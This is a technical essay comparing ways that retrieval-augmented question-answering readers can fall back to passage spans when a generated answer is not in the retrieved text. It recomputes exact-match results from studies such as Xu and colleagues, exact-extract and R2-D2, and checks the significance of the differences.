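Backing off loses its advantage over generation. It gets two fewer answers right on Natural Questions, effectively a tie, and 24 fewer on TriviaQA. For BART-large without joint training, the same calculation gives backing off an exact-match accuracy of 68.55 on TriviaQA, about 2.1 points below generation.

These figures are calculated from the published tables, on the assumption that Xu and colleagues used the same trained models for the full test sets and the answerable subset, and that they matched strings the same way when they scored answers and when they decided which questions were answerable.

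The attention extraction scores are a partial check on whether both tables used the same models. An extracted span should be right only within the answerable subset, so both tables should have the same number of right spans. Natural Questions has 1,806 on the full test set and 1,803 on the answerable subset, and TriviaQA has about 7,603 and 7,584. The close agreement suggests that the models were the same. The small differences perhaps arose because the rule for finding accepted answers in the passages was slightly stricter than the scoring rule, for example about punctuation.

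If backing off also got all of those extra questions right, its scores would rise to about 53.46 on Natural Questions and 71.11 on TriviaQA. It would still be practically tied with generation on Natural Questions, with one more correct answer, and would trail by only about four answers on TriviaQA.

Other evidence also suggests that the matching rule matters for differences this small. Izacard and Grave, whose retriever supplied the passages, report that the top 100 contained an accepted answer for 89.3% of Natural Questions test questions and 87.7% of TriviaQA test questions. Xu and colleagues' answerable subsets contain 89.6% and 88.1%. The differences are roughly 12 questions for Natural Questions and 45 for TriviaQA, about as many as backing off gained.

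### How often the discarded answers were right

We can use the paper's out-of-context rates of 6.2% and 11.2% to estimate the accuracy of the answers that the fallback removes and the spans that replace them.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context answers | 224 | 1,267 |
| Right, on answerable questions | 10 | 342 |
| Right, on the other questions | 14 | 73 |
| Share of discarded answers that were right | 10.7% | 32.8% |
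| Right replacements | 22 | 391 |
| Share of replacements that were right | 9.8% | 30.9% |

The discarded answers and their replacements were right about equally often, roughly a tenth of the time on Natural Questions and a third on TriviaQA. Backing off guarantees that the answer comes from the passages, but by this estimate it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

The percentages require a further assumption because Xu and colleagues give the two rates for a BART-large reader without saying whether it had joint training, and don't give separate rates for each model. If joint training made out-of-context answers rarer, both percentages would be higher, but their ratio would stay the same because it depends only on the counts of correct answers.

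EM may also overstate how much the replacements help. Some of the 22 and 391 correct replacements may only rewrite an already correct answer in a form EM accepts, such as changing "4 August 1961" to "August 4, 1961", and a user wouldn't notice any improvement.

### Figures from another FiD reader

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) provide a check on these estimates in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*. To learn when readers rely on parametric knowledge, they counted how often a FiD reader wrote an answer that was not in its 100 passages. The reader used the larger T5-large model and Izacard and Grave's retrieval method, and the questions came from the development sets instead of the test sets.

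| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-context answers, all questions | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Share of these that were right | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Out-of-context answers, answerable questions | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of these that were right | 0.8% | 38.1% |
| Out-of-context answers, other questions | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| Share of these that were right | 21.3% | 16.9% |

Out-of-context answers were about half as common as in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but a similar share were correct, about an eighth on Natural Questions and a quarter on TriviaQA. Dropping them would lower this reader's exact-match accuracy by about 0.4 points on Natural Questions and 1.6 on TriviaQA. The calculated losses for the jointly trained BART-large are higher, at 0.7 and 3.7 points, mainly because it had more such answers to drop.

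The agreement is closest on questions whose passages contain no accepted answer. Chen and colleagues' reader was right on 17.1% × 21.3% ≈ 3.6% of them in Natural Questions and 30.4% × 16.9% ≈ 5.1% in TriviaQA. For BART-large, the calculation above gives 14 out of 374 (3.7%) and 73 out of 1,347 (5.4%). These questions reversed the ranking on TriviaQA, so it is reassuring that a separate study found almost the same accuracy.

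The breakdown also shows that the fallback has little room to improve on generation. Only about 11% of the questions in Natural Questions and 12% in TriviaQA had no accepted answer in the passages, so no extracted span could be correct for them. Yet these questions produced more than half of the out-of-context answers.

Chen and colleagues didn't test replacements, but their figures imply that about 27% of the replacements for answerable questions would need to be right on Natural Questions, and 62% on TriviaQA, to match plain generation across the whole dataset. The TriviaQA figure is higher because the discarded answers there are right more often.

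### How much depends on the retriever

Whether backing off helps depends on how often the retriever misses the answer. Let u be the share of questions with no accepted answer in the passages, g the gain from backing off on the remaining questions, and s the generative reader's accuracy when the answer is missing. The change in EM across all questions is

(1 − u)g − us.

Backing off raises overall accuracy when u, the share of answers the retriever misses, is below g/(g + s). For the jointly trained BART-large on Natural Questions, g is 0.37 points and s is 3.7%, so the limit is about 9%. The retriever missed 10.4%. On TriviaQA the limit is about 8.3%, and the retriever missed 11.9%. The published comparison uses only the answerable subset, where u = 0, so it in effect assumes a perfect retriever.

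Backing off does worse with a weaker retriever. According to Izacard and Grave, the original Dense Passage Retriever found an accepted answer in its top 100 passages for 86.0% of test questions in Natural Questions and 85.0% in TriviaQA. With those rates and the same g and s, backing off would lower exact-match accuracy by about 0.2 points on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA.

In practice, g and s would change as well. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, gave FiD readers ten passages and varied how many were relevant to the question. When only one was relevant, a reader trained with one relevant passage scored 69.8, but a reader trained with three scored 53.9. A developer who changes the retriever would therefore need to test the fallback again, because the old reader's results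 may not carry over.

A generative reader can also answer some questions correctly without finding the answer in the retrieved documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reports that its reader did so on 11.8% of the Natural Questions test questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. If s were that high and g stayed at 0.37 points, backing off would help only if the retriever missed fewer than about 3% of the answers.

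However, that rate may not apply to a reader with 100 passages. Lewis and colleagues trained their reader with 5 or 10 documents per question, so some of the answers missing from them may have been easy ones that a longer list would have contained. For the same type of model with five passages, Chen and colleagues' figures on development questions imply an accuracy of only 4.7%.

Newer language models probably lose more accuracy under such a restriction. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and Gemma on questions with and without enough context to answer them. Accuracy fell when the context was insufficient, but the models still answered a large portion of the questions correctly. Insufficient context doesn't always mean that the answer string is missing, since a passage can contain the right words without establishing that they answer the question. Still, a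 model that can answer more questions without the passages will more often be right when the retriever fails, so a fallback that accepts only words from the passages will discard more right answers.

### Could the differences be chance?

Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs or significance tests, which matters because the gains from backing off are small. Akimoto and colleagues report standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 2 points for the EM of FiD readers, depending on the setting. A second run of the same training could produce different out-of-context answers and different attention, so a gain of 0.4 or 0.5 points might disappear.

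The published scores allow a limited test for a single trained model. McNemar's test compares two methods on the same questions. It is used to check whether the questions that only one method gets right are split between the two methods more unevenly than coin flips would split them.

On answerable Natural Questions, if the discarded answer and its replacement were never both right, backing off corrected 22 wrong answers and replaced 10 right answers with wrong ones. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. On TriviaQA, the corresponding counts were 391 and 342, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

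Some questions probably had two right answers, especially on TriviaQA, which accepts aliases. If half of the 342 discarded right answers were replaced by another right answer, the split would be 220 to 171, and the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would fall to about 1.5%. The gain on answerable questions could well be real for this model, but confirming it would require checking the individual answers.

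On the full test sets, assuming no question had two right answers, generation leads by 24 to 22 on Natural Questions and by 415 to 391 on TriviaQA. If the two strategies were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 40% on TriviaQA and higher on Natural Questions. With the same allowance for aliases, the TriviaQA figure is still around 30%. The evidence doesn't establish that either strategy is more accurate.

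The loss from dropping on TriviaQA is too large to dismiss in this way. Every difference in exact match between dropping and generation is a correct answer that dropping replaced with an empty string, and there were 342 of these on the answerable questions alone.

### Later comparisons

No one seems to have published a replication of the four-way comparison. Kedia and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues on the risk of hallucination but leave Xu and colleagues' scores out of their main results table, which lists other extractive and generative readers.

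The closest recent counterpart deals with longer answers. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split 916 detector-flagged answers into 7,926 claims, then used a language model to check each claim against the source text. For the 3,014 claims that failed, they compared deleting the claim, replacing it with a fragment of the source, and having a model rewrite it.

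Deletion is similar to dropping, and replacement is similar to backing off. But the replacement method chose fragments by word overlap instead of attention, and each fragment also had to pass a further check. Only 766 fragments passed, and the method deleted the other 2,248 claims.

According to each of the three language models used as judges, fewer answers contained unsupported content after deletion than after replacement. The differences were 7.5, 3.8 and 1.4 percentage points. Replacement kept 71.6% of the claims, and deletion kept 62.0%. Deletion did better on support, but backing off can't do worse than dropping on EM, so which strategy looks better depends partly on the measure.

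The absolute figures are less reliable than this ordering. The judges agreed poorly with one another, and even before repair they flagged unsupported content in at least 74% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

Mulakkayala and colleagues also discarded good answers. Of the 2,584 rejected claims they could match to human annotations, 1,549 (60%) contained no text that the annotators had marked as unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers the annotators considered clean.

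Replacement also introduced errors. In one restaurant description, the system rejected a claim that the ambience was "classy and casual" and replaced it with a source sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence was supported by the source but was about something else, and the study's retention measure counted it as preserved content. In a question-answering test with a short accepted answer, exact match would have counted a replacement like this as wrong.

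## What happens if the model must return its most probable span?

Xu and colleagues choose a fallback span by its attention weights. A generative reader assigns a probability to every string it could write, so a system could instead return the passage span that the reader is most likely to generate. *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?* (Castel, Ram and colleagues, 2021) introduced exact-extract, an algorithm that finds this span, and compared it with greedy decoding, which writes the most probable next token at each step. Izacard and Grave used greedy decoding for FiD.

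Greedy decoding can produce text that is not in the passage. It can also miss the model's most probable answer, because the most probable token at one step may leave only improbable options at the next. Exact-extract searches only spans of the passage and always finds the most probable one, though that span may still be incorrect.

### Scoring every span

The probability of an answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it and the probability that the answer then ends. A passage of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 spans, or 31,375 if n is 250. Scoring each span separately would repeat most of the computation.

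Exact-extract avoids the repetition because every span is the beginning of a suffix, the text from some token to the end of the passage. In the passage "Tom Hale retired", the spans "Tom", "Tom Hale" and "Tom Hale retired" all begin the same suffix. Since the suffix already exists, the decoder can process all of it in parallel, as in training, and compute the probability of every token in a single pass, whereas writing its own answer takes one pass per token because each token depends on the last. A passage of n tokens therefore needs n passes to cover all its spans, one for each starting position.

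Let the passage be the tokens t₁ to tₙ. For the suffix that starts at position i, one pass gives

ℓ(i, k) = log P(tᵢ₊ₖ | tᵢ … tᵢ₊ₖ₋₁),

e(i, j) = log P(end | tᵢ … tᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁),

where every probability also depends on the question and the passage. The first quantity is the log-probability of the next token after k tokens of the suffix. The second is the log-probability of stopping after j tokens, which the decoder does by writing a special end token. A running total then gives the log-probability of the first j tokens:

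L(i, 0) = 0,

L(i, j) = L(i, j − 1) + ℓ(i, j − 1).

The algorithm scores the span with start i and length j as L(i, j) + e(i, j) and returns the highest-scoring span.

For an invented example, take the question "Who ran the library before Ana Ruiz?" and the three-token passage "Tom Hale retired". Suppose the reader gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "Tom" 0.35, "Hale" 0.15 and "retired" 0.01. Greedy decoding picks "Thomas". If "Hale" then has a probability of 0.70 and the end token 0.95, it returns "Thomas Hale", which isn't in the passage. Exact-extract compares the six spans, shown here with ordinary probabilities instead of logarithms:

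| Span | Probability of the tokens | Probability of ending there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.028 |
| Tom Hale | 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 | 0.95 | 0.299 |
| Tom Hale retired | 0.315 × 0.02 = 0.0063 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| Hale | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| Hale retired | 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| retired | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The model returns "Tom Hale". At 0.299, this span is also more probable than the greedy answer, "Thomas Hale" (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.266). If the probability of "Hale" after "Thomas" were 0.90, "Thomas Hale" would rise to 0.342 and become the reader's most probable answer overall, but exact-extract would still return "Tom Hale".

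The end-of-sequence term is essential because without it a longer span could never score higher than its own beginning. Each added token multiplies the probability by at most 1. For example, "Tom", at 0.35, would score higher than "Tom Hale", at 0.315.

### Gains over greedy decoding

Castel and colleagues tested both methods on a version of T5-large (800 million parameters) that had been trained only to fill in masked stretches of text, never on labelled questions. Their prompt put a mask where the answer belonged, so that question answering resembled the model's training task.

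The eight datasets come from a benchmark that Ram, Kirstain and colleagues (2021) assembled for *Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection*. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so the results don't measure retrieval. Castel and colleagues fine-tuned the model on seven sizes of training set, doubling from 16 examples to 1,024, with five random samples of each size. They also tested it with no training examples and, on six datasets, with the full training set of about 100,000. Both decoding methods used the same fine-tuned models.

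The table gives token-level F1, with greedy decoding first and exact-extract second.

| Dataset | No examples | 16 examples | 1,024 examples | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 50.4 / 60.0 | 81.3 / 82.6 | 91.2 / 91.2 | 94.5 / 94.4 |
| TriviaQA | 61.7 / 67.9 | 70.6 / 74.8 | 79.9 / 80.5 | 82.8 / 83.4 |
| Natural Questions | 42.1 / 55.4 | 61.4 / 64.4 | 72.4 / 73.6 | 81.0 / 81.7 |
| NewsQA | 19.2 / 36.3 | 41.7 / 44.7 | 61.4 / 62.3 | 71.0 / 71.8 |
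| SearchQA | 24.0 / 34.7 | 61.9 / 64.1 | 83.0 / 82.9 | 87.8 / 87.6 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 / 51.3 | 66.3 / 65.9 | 78.7 / 78.3 | 83.0 / 82.1 |
| BioASQ | 55.5 / 62.8 | 74.7 / 73.8 | 94.2 / 93.3 | – |
| TextbookQA | 17.8 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 49.9 | 73.5 / 73.4 | – |

Without training examples, exact-extract won on every dataset, by 11.3 points on average. Castel and colleagues report an average lead of 2.8 points with 16 examples and 0.3 with 1,024, though the scores in their table give about 2.6 and 0.15. With full data, it led on three datasets and trailed on three, each time by less than a point.

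The gap between greedy decoding and exact-extract didn't close steadily on every dataset. On TriviaQA it grew from 4.2 points with 16 examples to 7.6 with 64, because greedy decoding got worse while exact-extract improved slightly. The SQuAD scores depend on more labelled data than the table shows, because the researchers used another 2,048 SQuAD examples to choose the training settings for all eight datasets.

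A smaller model needed more examples to close the gap. With T5-base, which has 250 million parameters, exact-extract led by an average of 7.3 points with no examples and 6.8 with 16. The lead fell to 2.2 points with 128 examples and was gone by 1,024.

### How often greedy answers were already spans

Castel and colleagues also counted how often greedy decoding produced a span of the passage anyway. These are the percentages:

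| Dataset | No examples | 16 examples | 1,024 examples | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33.1 | 87.4 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| TriviaQA | 68.7 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 92.7 |
| Natural Questions | 51.5 | 80.3 | 93.8 | 98.5 |
| NewsQA | 22.8 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 96.6 |
| SearchQA | 44.9 | 83.8 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA | 60.8 | 89.9 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| BioASQ | 48.2 | 89.1 | 93.8 | – |
| TextbookQA | 26.2 | 70.5 | 82.2 | – |

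With sixteen examples, a model went from copying a third of its SQuAD answers from the passage to copying seven-eighths of them. The decoding method stayed the same, but the model had learned from the examples that answers come from the passage.

A fallback would therefore be used most often when a model has had little or no training on the task. On SQuAD, it would replace two in three of the untrained model's answers and one in 200 of the fully trained model's. On TriviaQA, however, 7.3% of the fully trained model's answers still did not appear in the context, a higher share than after training on 1,024 examples, though some may have been correct rewordings.

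Models trained on open-domain questions probably learn a weaker tendency to copy from the passage. In Castel and colleagues' data, the passage always contains the answer, so the model can always answer by copying. A FiD reader also trains on questions whose passages lack the answer, which may partly explain why Xu and colleagues found higher out-of-context rates.

Operators now often prompt a general-purpose model without training it for the task, which is closer to the first column of the table. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) note that such models tend to "fix" text they should copy, for instance by correcting typos or capital letters. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) had three open models list spans of a text, each with a short piece of context copied from the input. The copied context did not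 occur in the input for 8.5% of the spans, and for 22.4% on questions about legal passages. Current models copy much more reliably than T5 did without training for the task, but their output still needs to be checked.

#### More probable answers are not always better

Exact-extract also changes answers that were already spans. On SQuAD with full data, 99.5% of greedy answers were spans, but exact-extract changed 7.8% of the answers, nearly all from one span to another, and F1 moved by a tenth of a point. For a trained reader, using the most probable span only when the generated answer does not appear in the context, as in backing off, would make more sense, but Castel and colleagues did not test that combination.

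Some of the changes were trivial. Greedy decoding might produce "the IRA" where exact-extract produced "IRA", which has fewer tokens whose probabilities lower the product.

The same tendency is a serious problem in machine translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively for the most probable translation of each sentence in an English-German test set and found that it was the empty string for more than half of them. Ordinary search produced usable translations partly because it missed the most probable ones.

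This problem seems less severe for short outputs. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) found that the empty string was almost never the most probable output of models that inflect words, and that greedy search often found the most probable output. Answers of a few words are probably closer to this case, and an algorithm that searches only the passage's spans cannot return an empty answer.

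### Teaching a model to copy without labelled questions

If training teaches a model to copy, the model might be able to learn this without seeing any questions. Castel and colleagues tried pretraining the model further with recurring span selection, which Ram and colleagues had devised for Splinter, a purely extractive model.

The method uses phrases that occur more than once in a passage. In one of Ram and colleagues' examples, "Roosevelt" appears three times in a text about the founding of the United Nations. They masked two occurrences and trained Splinter to point to the remaining one. The words around each mask act as a question, and the unmasked occurrence is the answer. They excluded phrases longer than ten tokens and those made up only of common function words.

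Castel and colleagues trained T5 on 100,000 Wikipedia examples, masking a single occurrence per passage and having the model write the missing words. After this training, which used no labelled questions, the share of greedy answers that were spans rose from 33% to 61% on SQuAD and from 52% to 85% on Natural Questions. F1 rose from 50.4 to 71.4 on SQuAD and from 42.1 to 57.2 on Natural Questions.

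More copying explains only part of the improvement. Exact-extract always returns a span, yet it also gained 9.4 points on SQuAD, so the model must have become better at choosing the right one. Greedy decoding overtook exact-extract on SQuAD, 71.4 to 69.4, though 39% of its answers were still not spans. The extra pretraining helped less once labelled questions were available. With 128 of them, it added only 0.3 points to greedy decoding on SQuAD.

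### When the answer starts inside a token

Castel and colleagues traced greedy decoding's small but consistent lead on HotpotQA and BioASQ to tokenisation. The lead seems odd because every answer in these datasets is supposed to be in the passage, but exact-extract can only combine whole tokens of the passage. T5 splits the text "(1971)" into "(19", "71" and ")", so exact-extract cannot produce the accepted answer, "1971", which is a single token when it stands alone.

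The model could return "(1971)", which would count as correct because the scoring program removes punctuation. But it has learned to write the year as one token, so it may give the bracketed version a low probability and return a different span. Greedy decoding writes "1971". A fallback that checks the finished string would accept this answer because those four characters occur in the passage.

To measure the effect, Castel and colleagues separated the test questions whose tokenised answer was missing from the tokenised passage. Six datasets had such questions, which made up between 2% and 9% of each, and the other two had none. With 1,024 training examples, exact-extract's F1 on BioASQ was 59.0 on these questions and 95.6 on the rest. On HotpotQA the scores were 64.2 and 79.1. If the affected questions were otherwise as easy as the others, the mismatch lowered overall F1 by about 2.2 points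 on BioASQ and 0.9 on HotpotQA, more than enough to account for greedy decoding's lead.

The same mismatch can also distort training. Sun, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Tokenization Consistency Matters for Generative Models on Extractive NLP Tasks*, found that it affected 96.1% of SQuAD training answers with BART's tokeniser, against 5.0% with T5's. BART treats a word differently after a space, and answers in training data usually lack that space. Adding it reduced the figure to 3.9%. On TriviaQA, however, the mismatch stayed above 72% with either tokeniser. (Castel and colleagues' figure for TriviaQA test questions is only 2%, perhaps because a question has several accepted answers and they needed just one to match.)

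A model that trains on mismatched answers has to translate the passage's tokens into different ones instead of copying them. Sun and colleagues addressed this by taking the training answer's tokens directly from the passage. For a BART-base model trained on SQuAD, this raised F1 by 1.0 point on SQuAD and by an average of 1.7 points on seven other datasets, and reduced out-of-context answers. More training made T5 copy slightly less on TriviaQA and SearchQA, possibly because they had the most mismatched answers of the five large datasets that both studies used.

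Attention extraction avoids the mismatch because it only looks up positions. In the "Stanford University" example from Xu and colleagues, exact-extract would have scored "Stanford" as a single token, but the model gave a higher probability to a different tokenization.

Castel and colleagues expect the problem to disappear with models that read characters or bytes, though the passage would then have several times as many starting positions. Newer methods keep ordinary tokens but match them to the passage less strictly. Semin and colleagues let a model continue a span with any token that fits the upcoming text, and Štulc and Drchal also let a span begin in the middle of a token. Both methods choose tokens one at a time, so they always return a span, but not necessarily the most probable one.

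### What it would cost with 100 passages

Exact-extract adds one decoder pass for every token of the text, while attention extraction adds none. The extra passes are manageable for a single passage, but a FiD reader with 100 passages of 250 tokens would need 25,000 decoder passes. It would also have to score about 3.1 million spans, even if each span had to stay within one passage.

Comparing the number of passes exaggerates the difference in running time. *FiDO* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy et al., 2022) showed that FiD spends most of its answering time in the decoder, even though the encoder performs about six times as many operations. At every step, the decoder loads the keys and values of all the passages from memory to process just one token. Exact-extract could process many tokens per load, so it would use the hardware more efficiently.

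By de Jong and colleagues' formulas, scoring every span with a model the size of BART-large would still take more than 500 times as many multiplications as reading the passages and generating one answer. Limiting spans to five tokens would reduce that to about 25 times. If the system kept that limit and ran the search only for out-of-context answers, which make up 6.2% of answers on Natural Questions, the average question would take about 2.6 times the usual computation.

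A system could skip many of the passes without losing the guarantee, because a span can't be more probable than its first token. One decoder step gives the probability of every possible first token. In the library example, the pass that starts at "Tom" finds a span with a probability of 0.299. The other two starting tokens have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.01, so no span that begins with them can be more probable. The saving would be smaller when the reader gives a high probability to an answer that isn't in the context, because every span then has a low probability and the most probable one could still start at many positions. Alternatively, a second model could propose a few spans, and the generative reader would score only those.

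The two methods also return different information. Attention extraction identifies a place in a particular passage, while exact-extract scores a sequence of tokens. If 20 passages contain "Tom Hale" in the same tokens, all 20 copies get the same probability, and a user who wants to check the answer doesn't learn which passage supports it. Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out that this kind of constrained decoding isn't available for models that operators can reach only through an API.

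Exact-extract takes extra computation, but it doesn't depend on well-trained attention. Returning the most probable span for every SQuAD question changed the fully trained T5-large's F1 from 94.5 to 94.4. On the same dataset, attention extraction worked well with BART-large only after joint training. An operator who can't retrain a reader therefore has reason to prefer the most probable span, at least for single passages. No published study seems to have tried both methods on the same reader, or exact-extract on 100 passages, where many more wrong spans could score higher than the right one.

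## Does a separate extractive model make a better fallback?

A generative reader would need a lot of computation to score every span in 100 passages. A separate extractive model can reduce that computation by proposing a short list of spans. It also gives a second estimate of the right span, which may be correct when the generative reader's is wrong.

### How R2-D2 chooses an answer

Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2021), in *R2-D2*, describe a system that works this way. It answers a question in five steps:

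1. The Dense Passage Retriever finds 200 passages, and a reranking model reorders them after reading each one together with the question.
2. An extractive reader built on ELECTRA-large, a pretrained encoder, reads the top 24 passages and proposes the most likely spans.
3. A FiD reader built on T5-large reads the top 25 passages and calculates the probability that it would generate each proposed span.
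4. A weighted sum combines the scores for each span.
5. The FiD reader also writes its own answer, and a classifier chooses between that answer and the best span.

For a span a in passage p, the combined score is

score(a) = w₁ log E(a) + w₂ log G(a) + w₃ log R(p) + w₄ log S(p),

where E and G are the span's probabilities according to the extractive and generative readers, and R and S are the passage's probabilities according to the retriever and the reranking model. The researchers fitted the weights on validation data so that the correct span would tend to score highest.

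As an invented example, suppose the question is "Who ran the library before Ana Ruiz?" The extractive reader gives "Ana Ruiz" a probability of 0.40 and "Tom Hale" 0.30, while the generative reader gives them 0.05 and 0.30. If both spans are in the same passage and the two readers have equal weights, the span with the higher product of the two probabilities wins. "Tom Hale" wins by 0.09 to 0.02, although the extractive reader alone would have returned "Ana Ruiz".

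The classifier in the last step takes two inputs, the combined score of the best span and the log-probability of the FiD reader's generated answer. Fajcik and colleagues trained it only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. The classifier doesn't check whether the generated answer appears in the passages.

### What the second reader adds

The table gives EM on the full test sets, with passage reranking.

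| Answer returned | Always a span? | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive reader's best span | Yes | 50.72 | 65.46 |
| Generated answer | No | 50.69 | 69.14 |
| Proposed span that the generative reader finds most probable | Yes | 52.44 | 68.01 |
| Span with the best combined score | Yes | 54.90 | 68.66 |
| Best span or generated answer, chosen by the classifier | No | 54.99 | 69.94 |

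The combined score can only return spans, yet it beat generation by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, or about 152 questions. On TriviaQA it trailed by half a point. Xu and colleagues' best reader scored 3.4 and 3.9 points lower on the same test sets when it extracted spans by attention. The systems differ in other ways too, but the effect of always returning a span evidently depends a good deal on how the system chooses the span.

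Letting the generative reader choose from the proposed spans is a version of exact-extract that takes less compute. It gained 1.8 points over free generation on Natural Questions and lost 1.1 on TriviaQA. Adding the extractive reader's probabilities brought the scores to 54.63 and 68.45, so the two passage scores contributed little.

The result on Natural Questions also held on EfficientQA, a set of 1,800 later questions collected in the same way, where the combined score was 4.7 points higher than generation. The result on TriviaQA depends on whether the passages are reranked. Without reranking, the combined score was 2.0 points higher than generation (67.42 to 65.38). Reranking helped the generative reader much more, probably because it read only 25 passages and had been missing useful ones further down the list.

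On Natural Questions, the classifier chose the generated answer for 3.5% of questions, which raised EM by 0.1 points, or about 3 questions. On TriviaQA, it chose the generated answer for 26.6% of questions, which raised EM by 1.3 points, or about 145 questions. Researchers have counted out-of-context answers for other FiD readers and found them on only 6% to 11% of TriviaQA questions, so many of the generated answers the classifier chose there were probably also spans from the context.

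Exact match (EM) may overrate systems that copy text, because the accepted answers in Natural Questions are themselves phrases from Wikipedia. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged the answers of 12 systems to 301 of its questions by hand. R2-D2 had a higher EM than a FiD reader with Izacard and Grave's improved retriever, 52.8 to 50.8, but the FiD reader was ahead by human judgement, 73.1% to 71.4%. Each gap is only five or six questions, so neither ranking is secure. But the purely extractive system gained the least from human marking, 12.9 points, while the FiD readers gained between 17 and 22. Some of R2-D2's lead over generation may therefore come from matching the form of the accepted answers.

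### Two kinds of reader make different mistakes

Adding any second model might improve accuracy, even if that model isn't extractive. To test this, Fajcik and colleagues trained three smaller extractive readers and three smaller generative ones, then averaged the probabilities of readers of the same type. On Natural Questions, two extractive readers together scored 1.5 points higher than one, and two generative readers scored 1.3 points higher than one. Combining one reader of each type gained 3.1 points over the extractive reader alone and 4.9 over the generative reader alone.

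Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *UnitedQA*. They trained three extractive and three generative readers, all with an EM of about 52 on Natural Questions, and counted how often each pair gave the same answer. Pairs of the same type agreed on more than half of the questions, while mixed pairs agreed on fewer than half. Equally accurate readers that often disagree must be right on partly different questions, unless both are wrong whenever they disagree.

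UnitedQA combines readers by a weighted vote, in which an extractive reader's answer counts 0.6 and a generative reader's 0.4. The best combination on the development set had two generative readers and one extractive reader. With these three readers, the vote is equivalent to a fallback rule. If the generative readers agree, their answer wins with a total of at least 0.8. If they disagree, the extracted answer wins with 0.6, or with 1.0 if one of them gave the same answer.

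This rule scored 54.7 on Natural Questions and 70.5 on TriviaQA. Three generative readers voting together scored 53.3 and 69.2, and three extractive readers scored 52.4 and 69.6. Cheng and colleagues also tried more complex combinations, such as adding the extractive reader's top answers to the generative reader's input, but none worked as well as the vote.

With only one reader of each type, the weights would always select the extracted answer, so this kind of vote needs a second generative reader to be useful. The vote also can't catch an error that the readers share. On EfficientQA, 29% of the answers on which the two types agreed were wrong according to exact match, though about 30% of a sample of 30 such answers turned out to be valid. One answer that was actually wrong gave 2007 as the last year the Saskatchewan Roughriders, a Canadian football team, had won the Grey Cup, when the accepted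 answer was 2013.

### Which reader suits which questions

Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely*, compared extractive and generative readers on 12 datasets that supply a text with each question. They trained the readers on six datasets and used the other six to test them on unfamiliar material. The scores are token-level F1.

Whether the generative or extractive reader did better depended on the pretrained network. When each reader trained on a single dataset, T5-base averaged 81.0 on the familiar datasets as a generative reader and 79.1 as an extractive one. BART-large did better as an extractive reader, averaging 77.3 compared with 70.2 as a generative one. However, the generative BART-large seems to have been poorly trained. Its F1 on SQuAD was only 78.8, whereas Xu and colleagues' BART-large had an exact match score of 84.2, and F1 can't be lower than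 exact match for the same answers. Training on all six datasets raised the generative BART-large's average to 78.6, slightly above the extractive version's 77.6.

Luo and colleagues conclude that extractive readers perform better on unfamiliar datasets. Their best extractive reader averaged 66.8 on these datasets and their best generative reader 63.7, but the extractive reader used the T5-large encoder while the generative reader used T5-base. When both used T5-base, the generative reader scored one to two points higher, so model size may explain much of the difference.

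On familiar datasets, extractive readers did better when the question and text together had fewer than about 600 words, and generative readers did better above that.

Copying helped most clearly when answers contained unusual characters. T5's tokeniser has no token for "ł" or "ń", so the generative reader wrote "Maria Skodowska-Curie" and "Katy Museum" where the texts had "Skłodowska" and "Katyń". An extractive reader only has to locate the name, and the system can then copy the original characters. On such answers in unfamiliar datasets, the generative T5 scored 59.3 and the extractive T5 scored 85.2. These answers made up 2% or less of the test questions, but a fallback triggered when the generated answer does not appear in the text would detect this error.

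### A string test or a score?

Backing off replaces a generated answer only if the answer doesn't appear in the passages. A better extractive model would make the replacements more accurate, but if the string test stayed the same, every wrong answer that appears in the passages would still be kept.

This limits the gain to about one point of EM at most, judging by Chen and colleagues' figures for a T5-large FiD reader. On Natural Questions, an extractive model that never made a mistake would add about 1.5 points by correcting every out-of-context answer to an answerable question. The string test would also discard some right answers, which reduces the largest possible net gain to about 1.1 points. The same calculation gives about 1.0 on TriviaQA.

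R2-D2's combined score gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions with imperfect models. Its generative reader had fewer passages than Chen and colleagues' reader and may have produced more out-of-context answers. But much of the gain probably came from questions where the generated answer was a span from the passages, but the wrong one.

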